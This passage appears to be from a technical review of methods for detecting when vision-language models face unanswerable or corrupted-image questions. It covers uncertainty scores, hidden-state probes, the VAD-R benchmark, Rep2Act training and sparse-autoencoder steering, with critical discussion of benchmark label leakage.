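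The method relies on Dempster–Shafer theory, an extension of probability theory. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to a light bulb being on. This could mean that they know on and off are equally likely, or that they have no idea. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes the two cases by representing ignorance as belief, or "mass", assigned to the set {on, off} as a whole.

Huang and colleagues give an example with three observers:

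| Observer | On | Off | On or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Observer 1 has the most ignorance, with a mass of 0.5 on the whole set. The conflict between two observers is the sum of the products of their masses on incompatible claims. For observers 1 and 2 it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18, and for observers 2 and 3 it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

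In an LVLM, the "observers" are the numbers in the model's last layer. Just before choosing a token, the model has a vector of features z₁, …, z_I, and a linear layer multiplies them by weights w_ij to get a logit for each token j. The method works as follows:

1. It turns each pair of a feature and a token into an evidence weight e_ij = α_ij z_i + β_ij. Here α_ij is w_ij minus the average weight of feature i over all tokens, and β_ij is an offset chosen to keep the total squared evidence as small as possible.
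2. A positive e_ij counts as evidence for token j, and a negative one as evidence against it. The method adds these up separately for each token to get e_j⁺ and e_j⁻.
3. It converts each total into a mass of 1 − exp(−e), which rises towards 1 as evidence accumulates.
4. It combines the masses for all J tokens in the vocabulary and computes

CF = Σ_j η_j⁺ η_j⁻ and IG = Σ_j exp(−e_j⁻),

where CF is conflict, IG is ignorance, and

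η_j⁺ = (exp(e_j⁺) − 1) / (Σ_k exp(e_k⁺) − J + 1),

η_j⁻ = 1 − exp(−e_j⁻) / (1 − Π_k (1 − exp(−e_k⁻))).

5. It averages the two scores over all the tokens in the answer.

The next table works this out for an invented vocabulary with only two tokens, "yes" and "no".

| Situation | "Yes": for, against | "No": for, against | CF | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Contradictory evidence | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
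| Hardly any evidence | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.81 |

The scores separate the last two situations, even though "yes" and "no" would each have a probability of 0.5 in both. But IG is higher for the clear answer than for the contradictory one, because it measures only how little evidence there is against each token, and strong support for "yes" doesn't lower it. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, IG mostly depends on how strong the evidence is against all the other tokens.

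The published formulas for the offset β_ij also differ. The proof uses each feature's average over the generated answer, while the main formula uses its current value, which would cancel the individual weights and leave only an average of them. Anyone reproducing the scores should check which version the released code uses.

The method is fast. For one InternVL model, generating an answer took about 0.096 seconds, and computing CF or IG added less than 0.005 seconds. Generating ten samples for semantic entropy took about 0.9 seconds. But the method needs the model's internal features, so it doesn't work with closed models.

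### The test on corrupted and restyled images

Huang and colleagues tested several kinds of failure, including what they call OOD failures. For these they used 1,300 yes-or-no questions about images with three kinds of corruption (zoom blur, noise and pixelation) or in three painting styles. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2 produced the images from captions, and the LVLM had to answer whether each image matched its original caption.

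They compared CF and IG with five other scores. Self-consistency measures how often ten sampled answers agree, and semantic entropy uses the same ten answers. Predictive entropy comes from the token probabilities, with or without a correction for length. HiddenDetect, developed to detect harmful requests, checks the hidden states for signs of refusal. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Score | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | MoF-7B | Average of the four | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
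|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 55.7 | 66.3 | 52.8 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 67.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 52.6 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| Predictive entropy | 69.0 | 77.9 | 56.4 | 63.0 | 66.6 | 71.4 |
| Predictive entropy, length-corrected | 68.9 | 78.6 | 56.3 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| HiddenDetect | 67.7 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 59.4 | 69.4 | 61.3 |
| Conflict | 80.9 | 99.6 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 89.4 | 73.1 |
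| Ignorance | 99.9 | 99.7 | 79.5 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 71.4 |

The lead over the other scores is very large for the four small models but nearly disappears for the 72-billion-parameter model. For that model, conflict is 1.4 points ahead of length-corrected entropy, and ignorance is no better than plain predictive entropy.

These AUROC figures measure how well a score separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones on altered images. The test has no normal images, so the figures don't measure OOD detection in the usual sense. They don't measure detection of unanswerable questions either, because every question in the test has a correct answer.

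A more serious problem is that the correct answer seems to be "yes" every time, because each picture is paired with the caption used to generate it. If so, a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%, but the four small models scored between 27.2% and 73.1%. Most of their errors must then be "no" answers, so separating right answers from wrong ones is nearly the same as separating "yes" from "no". Any number from the last layer that differs between these two words would separate them well, whether or not it measures ignorance. This could explain values as high as 99.9%, which are rare for any uncertainty score. Pairing half the pictures with false captions would test this explanation.

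Image generators also don't always draw what a caption describes, so some of the "no" answers may have been correct.

Huang and colleagues conclude that OOD failures come mainly from ignorance, and that wrong claims about objects or relations in a picture come mainly from conflict. The averages for the small models support this. On the 72-billion-parameter model, however, conflict was the better score for both kinds of error, although Huang and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent.

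### What a high score means

Difficulty, ambiguity, unfamiliar appearance and missing evidence can all make a model unsure. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores respond to different causes. They took blind people's photos and questions from VizWiz and sorted them by why people had disagreed about the answer. One group has poor images, another has vague or invalid questions, and a third, called cross-modal, has ambiguous references or too little visual evidence. The question about the closed cupboard would belong to the third. Each group has 122 to 150 different examples.

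The table shows how well each score separated these groups from clean examples, as AUROC in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Score | Poor image | Poor question | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 84 | 88 | 82 |
| Average token entropy | 81 | 81 | 78 |
| Self-judgement | 27 | 26 | 43 |
| Semantic entropy | 85 | 89 | 80 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 61 | 64 | 63 |
| Semantic entropy with VL-Uncertainty's sampling | 65 | 67 | 63 |

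Answer probability and semantic entropy did quite well in all three groups, so they do help detect bad inputs. But because they react to every cause, the user can't tell from a high score whether to retake the photo or rephrase the question. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer closed model, semantic entropy reached 81%, 83% and 75%. The cross-modal group was again the hardest.

VL-Uncertainty's altered inputs did not help here, since semantic entropy with the same sampling did at least as well. Self-judgement was worse than chance, so the model was more confident in its answers to the bad inputs than in its answers to the good ones. This may be partly because the prompt for this score contained only the question. Another possible reason is that the model correctly replied that a question was unanswerable and then judged this reply to be true.

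Even the better results may be partly misleading, because Wang and colleagues found that some scores may work because of differences in answer length. If a model names a colour in one word for a clean photo but writes a full sentence about a blurred one, answer probability will separate the two photos even if the model is equally sure of both answers.

They also altered clean inputs and found only a weak link between how much the scores rose and whether a correct answer became wrong. A score can rise because a photo is blurred, even though the model still answers correctly, and it can stay low when the model makes a new mistake.

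Invented sets of ten replies show how far uncertainty and answerability can differ:

| Question | Replies | Semantic entropy | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a kettle in a dim photo | "Red" six times, "orange" four times | 0.67 | Yes |
| Number of birds in a large flock | "40" four times, "41" three times, "42" three times | 1.09 | Yes |
| Contents of a closed cupboard | "Plates" ten times | 0 | No |
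| Contents of a closed cupboard | "I can't see inside" ten times | 0 | No |

The first two questions are difficult but have answers. The last two rows have the same score, although the model guesses in one and abstains in the other. A detector based on uncertainty therefore has to check separately whether the model abstained.

Detecting ambiguous questions has a similar problem. Some methods for text-only models generate several clarified versions of a question and measure how much the answers differ. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that this difference can reflect what the model knows instead of how ambiguous the question is. For example, the "bank" in "How old is the bank?" could be a building or the side of a river. If the model knows neither age and guesses "100 years" both times, the answers don't differ and the method misses the ambiguity.

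### Why the threshold needs data

These scores still need a threshold, and a fixed one, such as VL-Uncertainty's threshold of 1, doesn't work for every kind of question. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a threshold of 1 would never flag anything. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of samples: it is 1.61 nats for five and 2.30 for ten. Ignorance is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so a threshold set for one model may be meaningless for another.

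In one experiment, Huang and colleagues set thresholds for CF and IG with the Youden index, which picks the cut-off where the share of true cases flagged most exceeds the share of other cases flagged. This requires answers already labelled as right or wrong. Flagging an answer if either score was too high gave an accuracy of 87.3% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.3%. The published figures imply that about 82% of the examples belonged to the class being detected, so flagging every answer would have given an accuracy of about 82% and an F1 score of about 90%.

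Khan and Fu's score needs no validation data, which they present as an advantage of their method, but a user still has to choose how many rephrasings must agree. On the outside-knowledge questions, more than 40% of BLIP's answers were wrong even when all five agreed, and Khan and Fu could measure this only because they had the correct answers.

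## The VAD-R study of models that register missing evidence but answer anyway

Uncertainty scores don't flag an unsupported guess if the model makes the same guess every time. Such a model may still process its input differently when evidence is missing, and a detector with access to the hidden states could detect the difference. He and Chen report that hidden states separate answerable from unanswerable questions, even though the models usually answer both. To show this, they needed unanswerable questions that a classifier couldn't recognise from superficial clues, and they argue that existing benchmarks don't supply them.

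### An audit of three benchmarks

Their audit covers MM-UPD and two benchmarks with subtler problems. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,354 questions about four kinds of image, and roughly half of the questions are unanswerable. Annotators wrote yes-or-no questions about things in photographs of busy scenes that are hidden, too small to make out or outside the frame. They added random functions to screenshots of code or cut lines short. They also deleted a necessary condition from geometry questions and blanked out a necessary cell in tables.

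In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) altered about 10,000 items from an older dataset. A program replaced a noun, negated the question, swapped the image for a similar one, masked the relevant object or covered it with another part of the image. At least three crowd workers then decided by majority vote whether each altered question still had an answer.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. He and Chen gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B each item without the image, and then the image without the question and options. They trained a two-layer probe to predict from the last prompt token's hidden state whether the complete item was answerable. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent on items it was not trained on. Always guessing the more common label would score 50% to 57%, depending on the row.

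| Benchmark and part | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, absent answer (AAD) | 99.84 | 57.40 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible answer set (IASD) | 98.10 | 50.00 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible visual question (IVQD) | 50.01 | 74.71 |
| MM-UPD, all | 90.17 | 54.37 |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.93 | 50.13 |
| TUBench, code | 57.29 | 61.88 |
| TUBench, geometry | 77.24 | 50.00 |
| TUBench, tables | 50.00 | 99.67 |
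| UNK-VQA, all | 54.04 | 52.59 |

He and Chen describe the high numbers as label leakage. That description is unfair for the IASD samples, almost half of MM-UPD, because their irrelevant options are meant to be recognisable from the text.

The criticism is valid for AAD, where a model should need the picture to see that the correct option is missing. The number of options probably reveals the label, as it may have in the CLIP-UP tests. The audit used 3,178 solvable and 2,359 unsolvable AAD samples. These counts are consistent with 820 questions if every rotation of the options counts as a sample and the unsolvable versions have one fewer option. If the original questions all have three or four options, labeling every list of fewer than four "unsolvable" would be correct for about 94% of samples.

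In IVQD, the image alone should give no signal, but the probe reached 74.71%. He and Chen attribute this to replacement images coming from different sources, so these images must differ from the originals more than images from a shared pool would be expected to.

The leak is most obvious in TUBench's tables, because only the unanswerable ones have blanked-out cells. Among the photograph questions, one unanswerable example asks whether a television screen is larger than 15 inches, which hardly any photo could settle. A person could also guess from the wording that this question is unanswerable, so some of the 77.93% reflects real information about answerability.

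A probe can exploit these clues because it learns from labelled examples that a blank cell means "unanswerable". A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark has no such labels. He and colleagues tested whether such models still treat blanks as a clue by blanking out irrelevant cells in answerable tables. The closed models they tested did about as well as on the original tables, so they weren't treating every blank as a reason to abstain. The audit therefore undermines detectors trained on such benchmarks more than it undermines the published scores of models not trained on them.

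He and Chen also criticize earlier benchmarks for always telling the model that it may abstain. This is not true of MM-UPD, because Miyai and colleagues also tested models without that hint.

TUBench supports the view that random mismatches between pictures and questions are too easy. GPT-4o recognised 60% of 50 unanswerable questions about photographs as unanswerable. It recognised 98% when the pictures were replaced with random ones, and 88% when the replacements were chosen to resemble the originals.

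### How He and Chen built VAD-R

VAD-R stands for Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales. It has 1,852 open-ended questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. He and Chen built it in four steps:

1. The model Qwen3.5-122B wrote questions about photographs from DOCCI, a collection with detailed descriptions. It added a step-by-step explanation to each question and, for the unanswerable ones, the kind of evidence that was missing. A first quality check left 30,386 questions.
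2. A text-only probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted whether each question was answerable. He and Chen kept roughly the third on which it did worst, which left 8,357 questions.
3. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the 4,066 unanswerable ones against their pictures, and 926 passed.
4. He and Chen added 926 answerable questions and set aside 1,226 questions for training, 326 for development and 300 for testing.

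One question is about the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. Among the unanswerable questions, 52% are about something too small or lacking detail, 44% something hidden and 11% something cut off by the frame (a question can have several labels). Only 9.5% are about an object that isn't there. The question about the closed cupboard would fall in the hidden category.

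On the test questions, text-only and image-only probes reached 48.22% and 47.56%, about the level of guessing. This is partly because the filter in step 2 had already removed questions that the same model's text features could predict. The probes were also trained on only 300 VAD-R questions. That would be enough to find a clue as strong as TUBench's blank cells, which the probe learned from 400 examples, but perhaps not a weak one.

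The filter can also favour wrongly labelled questions, since a label may surprise a text-only probe either because the question is difficult or because the label is wrong. Step 3 should remove many wrongly labelled unanswerable questions, but the answerable ones went through no such check. A human expert reviewed 100 test questions and found 93 correct, six wrong and one borderline.

### Asking for an answer and asking for a judgement

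He and Chen tested 11 models in two ways. In direct answering, the prompt contained only the picture and the question. In explicit judgement, the prompt also included "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?", and the model had to reply yes or no. Qwen3.6-27B classified the direct replies as answers or abstentions.

The table gives percentages. The last column is the share of answerable questions that a model wrongly judged unanswerable.

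| Model | Unanswerable: abstained when asked directly | Unanswerable: flagged when asked to judge | Answerable: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0 | 60.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3 | 68.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 6.7 |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4 | 78.0 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 61.6 |
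| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 9.9 |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3 | 94.9 | 31.6 |

The models answered nearly every question when asked directly. When asked to judge whether a question was answerable, they identified most of the unanswerable ones but also rejected many valid ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged almost every unanswerable question, largely because it rejected most questions of either kind.

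The improvement is still more than a general shift towards "no". Action accuracy measures how often a model is right to answer or abstain, regardless of whether its answer is correct. It rose from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones. Always answering would score 50% on this balanced test.

Qwen3.6-27B had already approved every unanswerable question in the test, so its 96.7% score partly measures agreement with its own earlier judgments. That overlap doesn't explain the high scores of Gemini and Claude. The three closed models are small, cheap ones, so their results may not apply to the strongest systems.

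Some of the direct answers may also be reasonable responses to the prompt. A user who asks how many birds are in a flock may want an estimate, whereas the judgement prompt asks whether a viewer could answer *reliably*. Counting questions make up 42% of the test, and every untrained model abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable ones. The four Qwen models abstained on about two thirds of the unanswerable questions about where something is. But the models answered most of the unanswerable questions about colours, materials and printed text, where a guess is less useful. For example, one reply gave "6" as the number on the unreadable billboard.

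### The answerability direction

A model's ability to judge a question when asked doesn't show that it registers the missing evidence while answering. To test this, He and Chen compared hidden states under the two prompts. At each layer, they took the hidden state h(x) of the last prompt token, just before the reply begins. They averaged these vectors over the answerable training questions to get μ_A and over the unanswerable ones to get μ_U. The answerability direction is the line from one average to the other, scaled to length one:

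d = (μ_A − μ_U) / ‖μ_A − μ_U‖.

The score of a new input is its position along this line,

z(x) = (h(x) − c)·d / σ,

where c is the midpoint between the averages and σ is the spread of the training scores. A positive score puts the input on the answerable side.

Suppose the hidden states have only two components, with μ_A = (4, 1), μ_U = (2, 1) and σ = 0.8. The direction is then (1, 0) and the midpoint c is (3, 1). A question with hidden state (3.4, 6) scores 0.5, and one with (2.2, −3) scores −1. The second component has no effect on the score. Subtracting c and dividing by σ don't affect the AUROC.

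For Qwen2.5-VL-3B at layer 31, a direction learned from hidden states under the judgement prompt gave an AUROC of 91.95% on the development questions. When He and Chen applied the same direction to hidden states from direct answering, the AUROC was 90.01%. For the 7-billion-parameter version at layer 22, the corresponding figures were 94.51% and 93.98%. Information about missing evidence was therefore available before the model began to answer, in much the same form as when it was judging the question.

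It is less certain what the direction measures. More than half of the unanswerable questions are about something too small or unclear, so a signal for "hard to see" would separate many of them from the answerable ones, but it would also mark difficult questions that do have answers. A probe can show that hidden states contain useful information, but not that the model uses it, let alone that it uses it to decide when to abstain.

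He and Chen suggest that training rewards models for giving answers, which is plausible, but they don't test this directly. They did find that, in the last layer of the smaller model, switching the prompt from direct answering to judgement moved the average hidden state by 10.33 along the answerability direction and by 91.09 at right angles to it. Most of the change was therefore unrelated to the answerability signal, and may reflect the different task and the expected yes-or-no reply.

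They also tried training the model so that its position on this line during direct answering matched its position during judgement. With this step added to the same fine-tuning, action accuracy rose only from 76.67% to 77.33%.

### An earlier probe on the first token's scores

*The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already predicted answerability before the reply begins. It trained a logistic regression on LLaVA's logits for the first token of the reply, one for each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, to predict whether questions in VizWiz, the collection of blind people's photos, were answerable.

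For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe on the logits of the reply's first token had an AUROC of 90.05%. When Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether the question was answerable and used the probability of one reply token as the score, the AUROC was 75.46%. Probes on later tokens did worse than the first-token probe, except at the token that ends the reply. A model computes the first token's logits from the final hidden state of the last prompt token, so the first-token probe and the answerability direction use closely related information.

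Zhao and colleagues also found that a classifier using only CLIP's vectors for the picture and the question reached 86.19% on the same task, and one using only the picture reached 80.03%. On another set of deceptive questions, such as one about three cats when the photo shows two, a classifier using only CLIP's text vector reached 92.10%. They concluded from these results that the datasets were biased, and suggested pairing similar questions about the same image, one answerable and one not.

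VAD-R is a stricter test, since neither the text nor the image alone predicts its labels well. He and Chen's first-token probe, trained on VAD-R, reached an AUROC of 90.71% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 95.82% for the 7B version. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, reached about 69% for both models. This is good evidence that the signal combines information from the image and the question, and that sampled answers don't capture all of it.

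Zhao and colleagues also used their probe to control the reply. If the probe detects an unanswerable question, a program starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and the model completes the sentence. On VAD-R, this gave the 3-billion-parameter model an action accuracy of 81.33%, but the reasons were often wrong. For the billboard question, for example, the model wrote that there was no billboard. Content accuracy, which requires a correct answer or a correct reason for abstaining, was 26%, lower than the untrained model's 30%.

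### Turning the signal into a decision

He and Chen's own method, Rep2Act (for "representation to action"), makes the model decide whether to answer before it writes anything else. The reply starts with a decision token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, followed by the reasoning and then the answer or refusal. The method chooses the token as follows:

1. It scales the last prompt token's hidden states from several later layers to length one and averages them. A small classifier turns the average into a probability P_H that the question is answerable.
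2. It takes the model's logits v_A and v_U for the two decision tokens and converts them into a second probability, P_V.
3. It computes P = αP_H + (1 − α)P_V and chooses A if P is at least 0.5.

α, chosen using the development questions, is 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger one. With α = 0.50, P_H = 0.3 and P_V = 0.6, the combined probability is 0.45 and the model abstains, although its token scores favoured answering.

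Training first fits the small classifier and then adjusts the classifier and the model together, using LoRA weights for the model. It combines four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the second penalises the small classifier for choosing the wrong label. The third, the signed margin loss, is

L_margin = max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U)),

where s is 1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. For an unanswerable question with v_A = 2.0 and v_U = 2.4, the loss is 0.6. The model already prefers the right token, but training continues to widen the gap until it reaches 1.

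The fourth loss makes the rest of the reply follow the decision. Without it, a model can choose U and then answer anyway. Let N(b) be the average negative log-probability per token of the correct text after decision b. The program computes N(wrong decision) − N(right decision) for the reasoning and for the answer, and averages the two differences to get g. The loss is

L_contrast = max(0, 0.1 − g).

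It reaches zero once the correct text is sufficiently more likely after the right decision than after the wrong one.

On the VAD-R test, action accuracy rose from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the larger one. Ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller model on detailed answers and refusals, without the decision token, reached 77.67%, which is about 21 of the 30 points it gained.

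The two new losses contributed most of the remaining improvement. Action accuracy was 73.00% with the decision token and the small classifier but neither new loss. Adding only the margin loss raised it to 78.33%, and adding only the contrastive loss raised it to 78.00%. With both losses, accuracy was 86.33%, and the reply matched the decision in 99.33% of cases.

Rep2Act is hardly better as a detector than the earlier first-token probe. On the larger model, its AUROC was 93.82%, two points lower than the probe's. Its advantage is that it gets the model to act on the signal and write a reply that fits the decision.

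The trained 3-billion-parameter model also refused 13% of the answerable VAD-R questions, while the untrained model refused none. On three standard VQA tests, accuracy fell by at most 0.64 points, so Rep2Act seems to cause few refusals on ordinary questions. However, those tests used only the decision tokens' scores, without the small classifier that contributes to decisions on VAD-R.

### Results on other benchmarks

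He and Chen claim that Rep2Act generalises to new kinds of data. They applied the 3-billion-parameter model to TUBench and UNK-VQA without further training. The table shows AUROC in per cent for several detectors built on the same model.

| Detector | VAD-R | TUBench | UNK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 69.44 | 53.54 | 51.34 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 61.01 | 53.12 | 50.96 |
| First-token probe | 90.71 | 57.07 | 55.55 |
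| Rep2Act | 92.98 | 57.19 | 57.71 |

Rep2Act ranks first on both new benchmarks, but an AUROC of 57% is close to chance. It labelled 54.21% of questions correctly on TUBench and 55.37% on UNK-VQA. Always giving the more common label would have scored about 51% and 54%.

The new benchmarks are harder in general, since semantic entropy, which uses VAD-R only to set a threshold, also did worse on them. But the trained detectors also lost most of their lead. The first-token probe was 21 points ahead of semantic entropy on VAD-R and less than five points ahead on the others. Most of what the probes had learned was evidently specific to VAD-R.

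The main evidence for generalisation is a second test with TUBench's own prompts, which offer "unanswerable" as a reply. Rep2Act had an average F1 score of 53.3% for detecting unanswerable questions, compared with 52.2% for GPT-4o and 37.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. Both GPT models are old, and F1 scores on this test favour models that abstain often. According to He and colleagues, calling every question unanswerable gives a score of about 65%. They also report 60.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which He and Chen leave out of their comparison. GPT-4o is more accurate than Rep2Act, at 66.7% against 64.9%.

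The results for each part of TUBench show where Rep2Act helped. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Part of TUBench | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | With Rep2Act |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| Code | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Geometry | 54.5 | 60.2 |
| Tables | 55.3 | 71.8 |
| Average | 59.2 | 64.9 |

After training on VAD-R, which consists entirely of photographs, the model became less accurate on TUBench's photographs. It improved on the other three parts, most of all on the tables, where the missing evidence is a visible blank. If the model had learned a general sense of what a picture can't show, one would expect it to improve on photographs too. Training may instead have made it more willing to abstain when the prompt allows it, without improving its judgement of photographs.

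Results on UNK-VQA are weaker evidence against the method, because hardly anything does well on that dataset. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of LLaVA-1.6 on UNK-VQA's own training questions. One improved from 48.18% to 58.00% at telling answerable from unanswerable questions, and the other fell from 56.98% to 56.35%. The labels may partly explain this, since crowd workers most often called a question unanswerable because it was unclear, and people can easily disagree about that.

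That explanation doesn't apply to TUBench's photographs, since GPT-4o classified 80.2% of those questions correctly with no training on them. If He and Chen pooled TUBench's four parts before computing the overall AUROC, a detector that ranks questions fairly well within each part could still get a near-chance result, because its scores may be higher overall for tables than for photographs. However, a user who receives a mixture of images would have the same problem and would need a different threshold for each kind.

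### Labelled questions as a new reference set

The answerability direction requires labelled questions, though not the model's training data. The averages μ_A and μ_U play the same role as the class means in Mahalanobis distance, so the 1,226 VAD-R training questions are a reference set. The development questions are a second one, since He and Chen used them to choose α.

This set differs from the classical kind because half of its examples are abnormal. As with outlier exposure, training on these examples may not prepare a detector for other kinds of abnormality. VAD-R covers small, hidden and cropped things in photographs, so a probe trained on it may not detect an incomplete line of code or a missing condition in a geometry problem.

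A user can fit a new probe without changing the model, sometimes with little labelled data. Zhao and colleagues used 20,523 questions for VizWiz but only 200 for the deceptive questions. Someone running a household assistant could label a few hundred requests, including some about closed cupboards, and fit a probe to those. The probe would need the model's hidden states or its full set of first-token logits, which closed models usually don't provide.

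The judgement prompt needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. He and Chen tried no other way of detecting unanswerable questions on closed models. But a user needs a set of questions known to have answers to find out how often a model will reject valid ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 10% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 62%.

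## Changing a model's internal features so that it declines to answer

He and Chen trained their models to act on signs of missing evidence in the hidden states. Activation steering instead adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) built this vector with a sparse autoencoder and compared steering with the simpler approach of discarding any answer for which the model's confidence seems low.

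### Sparse autoencoders

Hidden states are hard to interpret because a single number in one rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder turns the hidden state h into one activation per direction, or "feature":

a(h) = TopK(ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the few largest values. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state,

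ĥ = Σ_j a_j d_j + b_dec,

where d_j is the direction of feature j. Training adjusts both parts so that ĥ is as close as possible to h.

Suppose a hidden state h has two components, and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If h = (3.6, 4.8), an encoder that takes the dot product of h with each direction gives 3.6, 4.8 and 6. If the encoder keeps only the largest value, the decoder can still rebuild h exactly from the third feature alone, because 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8).

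Hasanov and colleagues mainly studied LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, an old model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. They used an existing SAE with 32,768 features for each layer. SAEs are trained without labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature responds to. Features that help rebuild a hidden state may also help little with a particular task, as Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues found when they steered CLIP in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025).

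### Finding the features

To find features related to abstaining, Hasanov and colleagues took 5,000 answerable questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. They made 20,000 unanswerable questions from them, 5,000 in each of four ways:

- pairing the question with a different image
- asking about an object that isn't in the picture
- adding a false assumption to the question
- replacing the correct option with a wrong one.

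Every question has four options, one of which is "Unanswerable", placed in a random position. The fourth method replaces the correct option instead of deleting it, so a model can't infer the label from the number of options.

They then kept only the questions that LLaVA handled correctly. The "abstain" group has unanswerable questions for which the model chose "Unanswerable", and the "commit" group has answerable questions for which it chose the right answer. For each feature, they computed the difference in average activation at the last prompt token,

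Δ_j = mean of a_j over the abstain group − mean of a_j over the commit group.

The best abstention feature alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 87.2% at layer 16, 92.8% at layer 20 and 99.8% at layer 24. Rebuilding the question set with three different random seeds gave the same top five features each time.

The 99.8% separation could come from a feature that tracks the model's choice of answer, even if that feature had nothing to do with the evidence in the picture. In every abstain example the model was about to choose "Unanswerable", and in every commit example it was about to choose something else. Hasanov and colleagues also caution that high separation on these questions doesn't make a feature a general detector.

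Another way to choose a direction is by its effect. For text-only models, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) adds each candidate direction to the hidden states and keeps the one that most favours the first token of the word "unanswerable".

### The steering formula and the gate

Dr. No scales each chosen direction to length one and adds up the directions in each group. If v_A is the sum for the top abstention features and v_C the sum for the top commitment features, the new hidden state at prompt token t is

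h̃_t = h_t + g(x) α (v_A − v_C).

The strength α is the same for every input, while the gate g(x) varies with the input between 0 and 1. The final version uses three features from each group and changes one layer at every prompt token, including the image tokens. It doesn't alter the reply tokens, but the model generates them from the changed prompt states. Steering added about 1% to the running time.

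The gate is there to protect answerable questions. If u(x) is the average activation of the abstention features at the last prompt token, then

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − τ)/T)),

where τ is the midpoint between the two groups' average readouts and T is a quarter of the distance between them. An input at the abstain average therefore always gets a gate of 0.88, and one at the commit average gets 0.12. The table illustrates this with the best layer-24 feature, whose averages were 19.87 and 4.53, and a strength of 5.

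| Readout u(x) | Gate | Strength applied |
|---|---|---|
| 19.87 (abstain average) | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 4.53 (commit average) | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The gate strengthens an existing tendency to abstain. If a model says that a closed cupboard contains plates and its abstention features are barely active, the gate stays almost shut. The VAD-R results suggest that hidden states can still indicate that evidence is missing in such a case, but Dr. No took its abstention features only from questions on which the model abstained.

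### Comparison with rejecting uncertain answers

The next table shows LLaVA's dual accuracy on MM-UPD's three problem types: absent answers (AAD), incompatible answer sets (IASD) and incompatible visual questions (IVQD). The rejection methods replace an answer with an abstention if the answer's uncertainty score is too high. The abstention prompt is an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the image doesn't support an answer.

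| Method | AAD | IASD | IVQD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 | 38.4 |
| Abstention prompt | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| Rejection by log-probability | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 48.1 |
| Rejection by entropy | 40.3 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 48.0 |
| Rejection by self-judgement | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 47.1 |
| Rejection by semantic entropy | 36.9 | 42.3 | 52.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection by stated confidence | 25.7 | 39.7 | 54.7 | 40.0 |
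| Dr. No | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| Dr. No with abstention prompt | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 49.2 |

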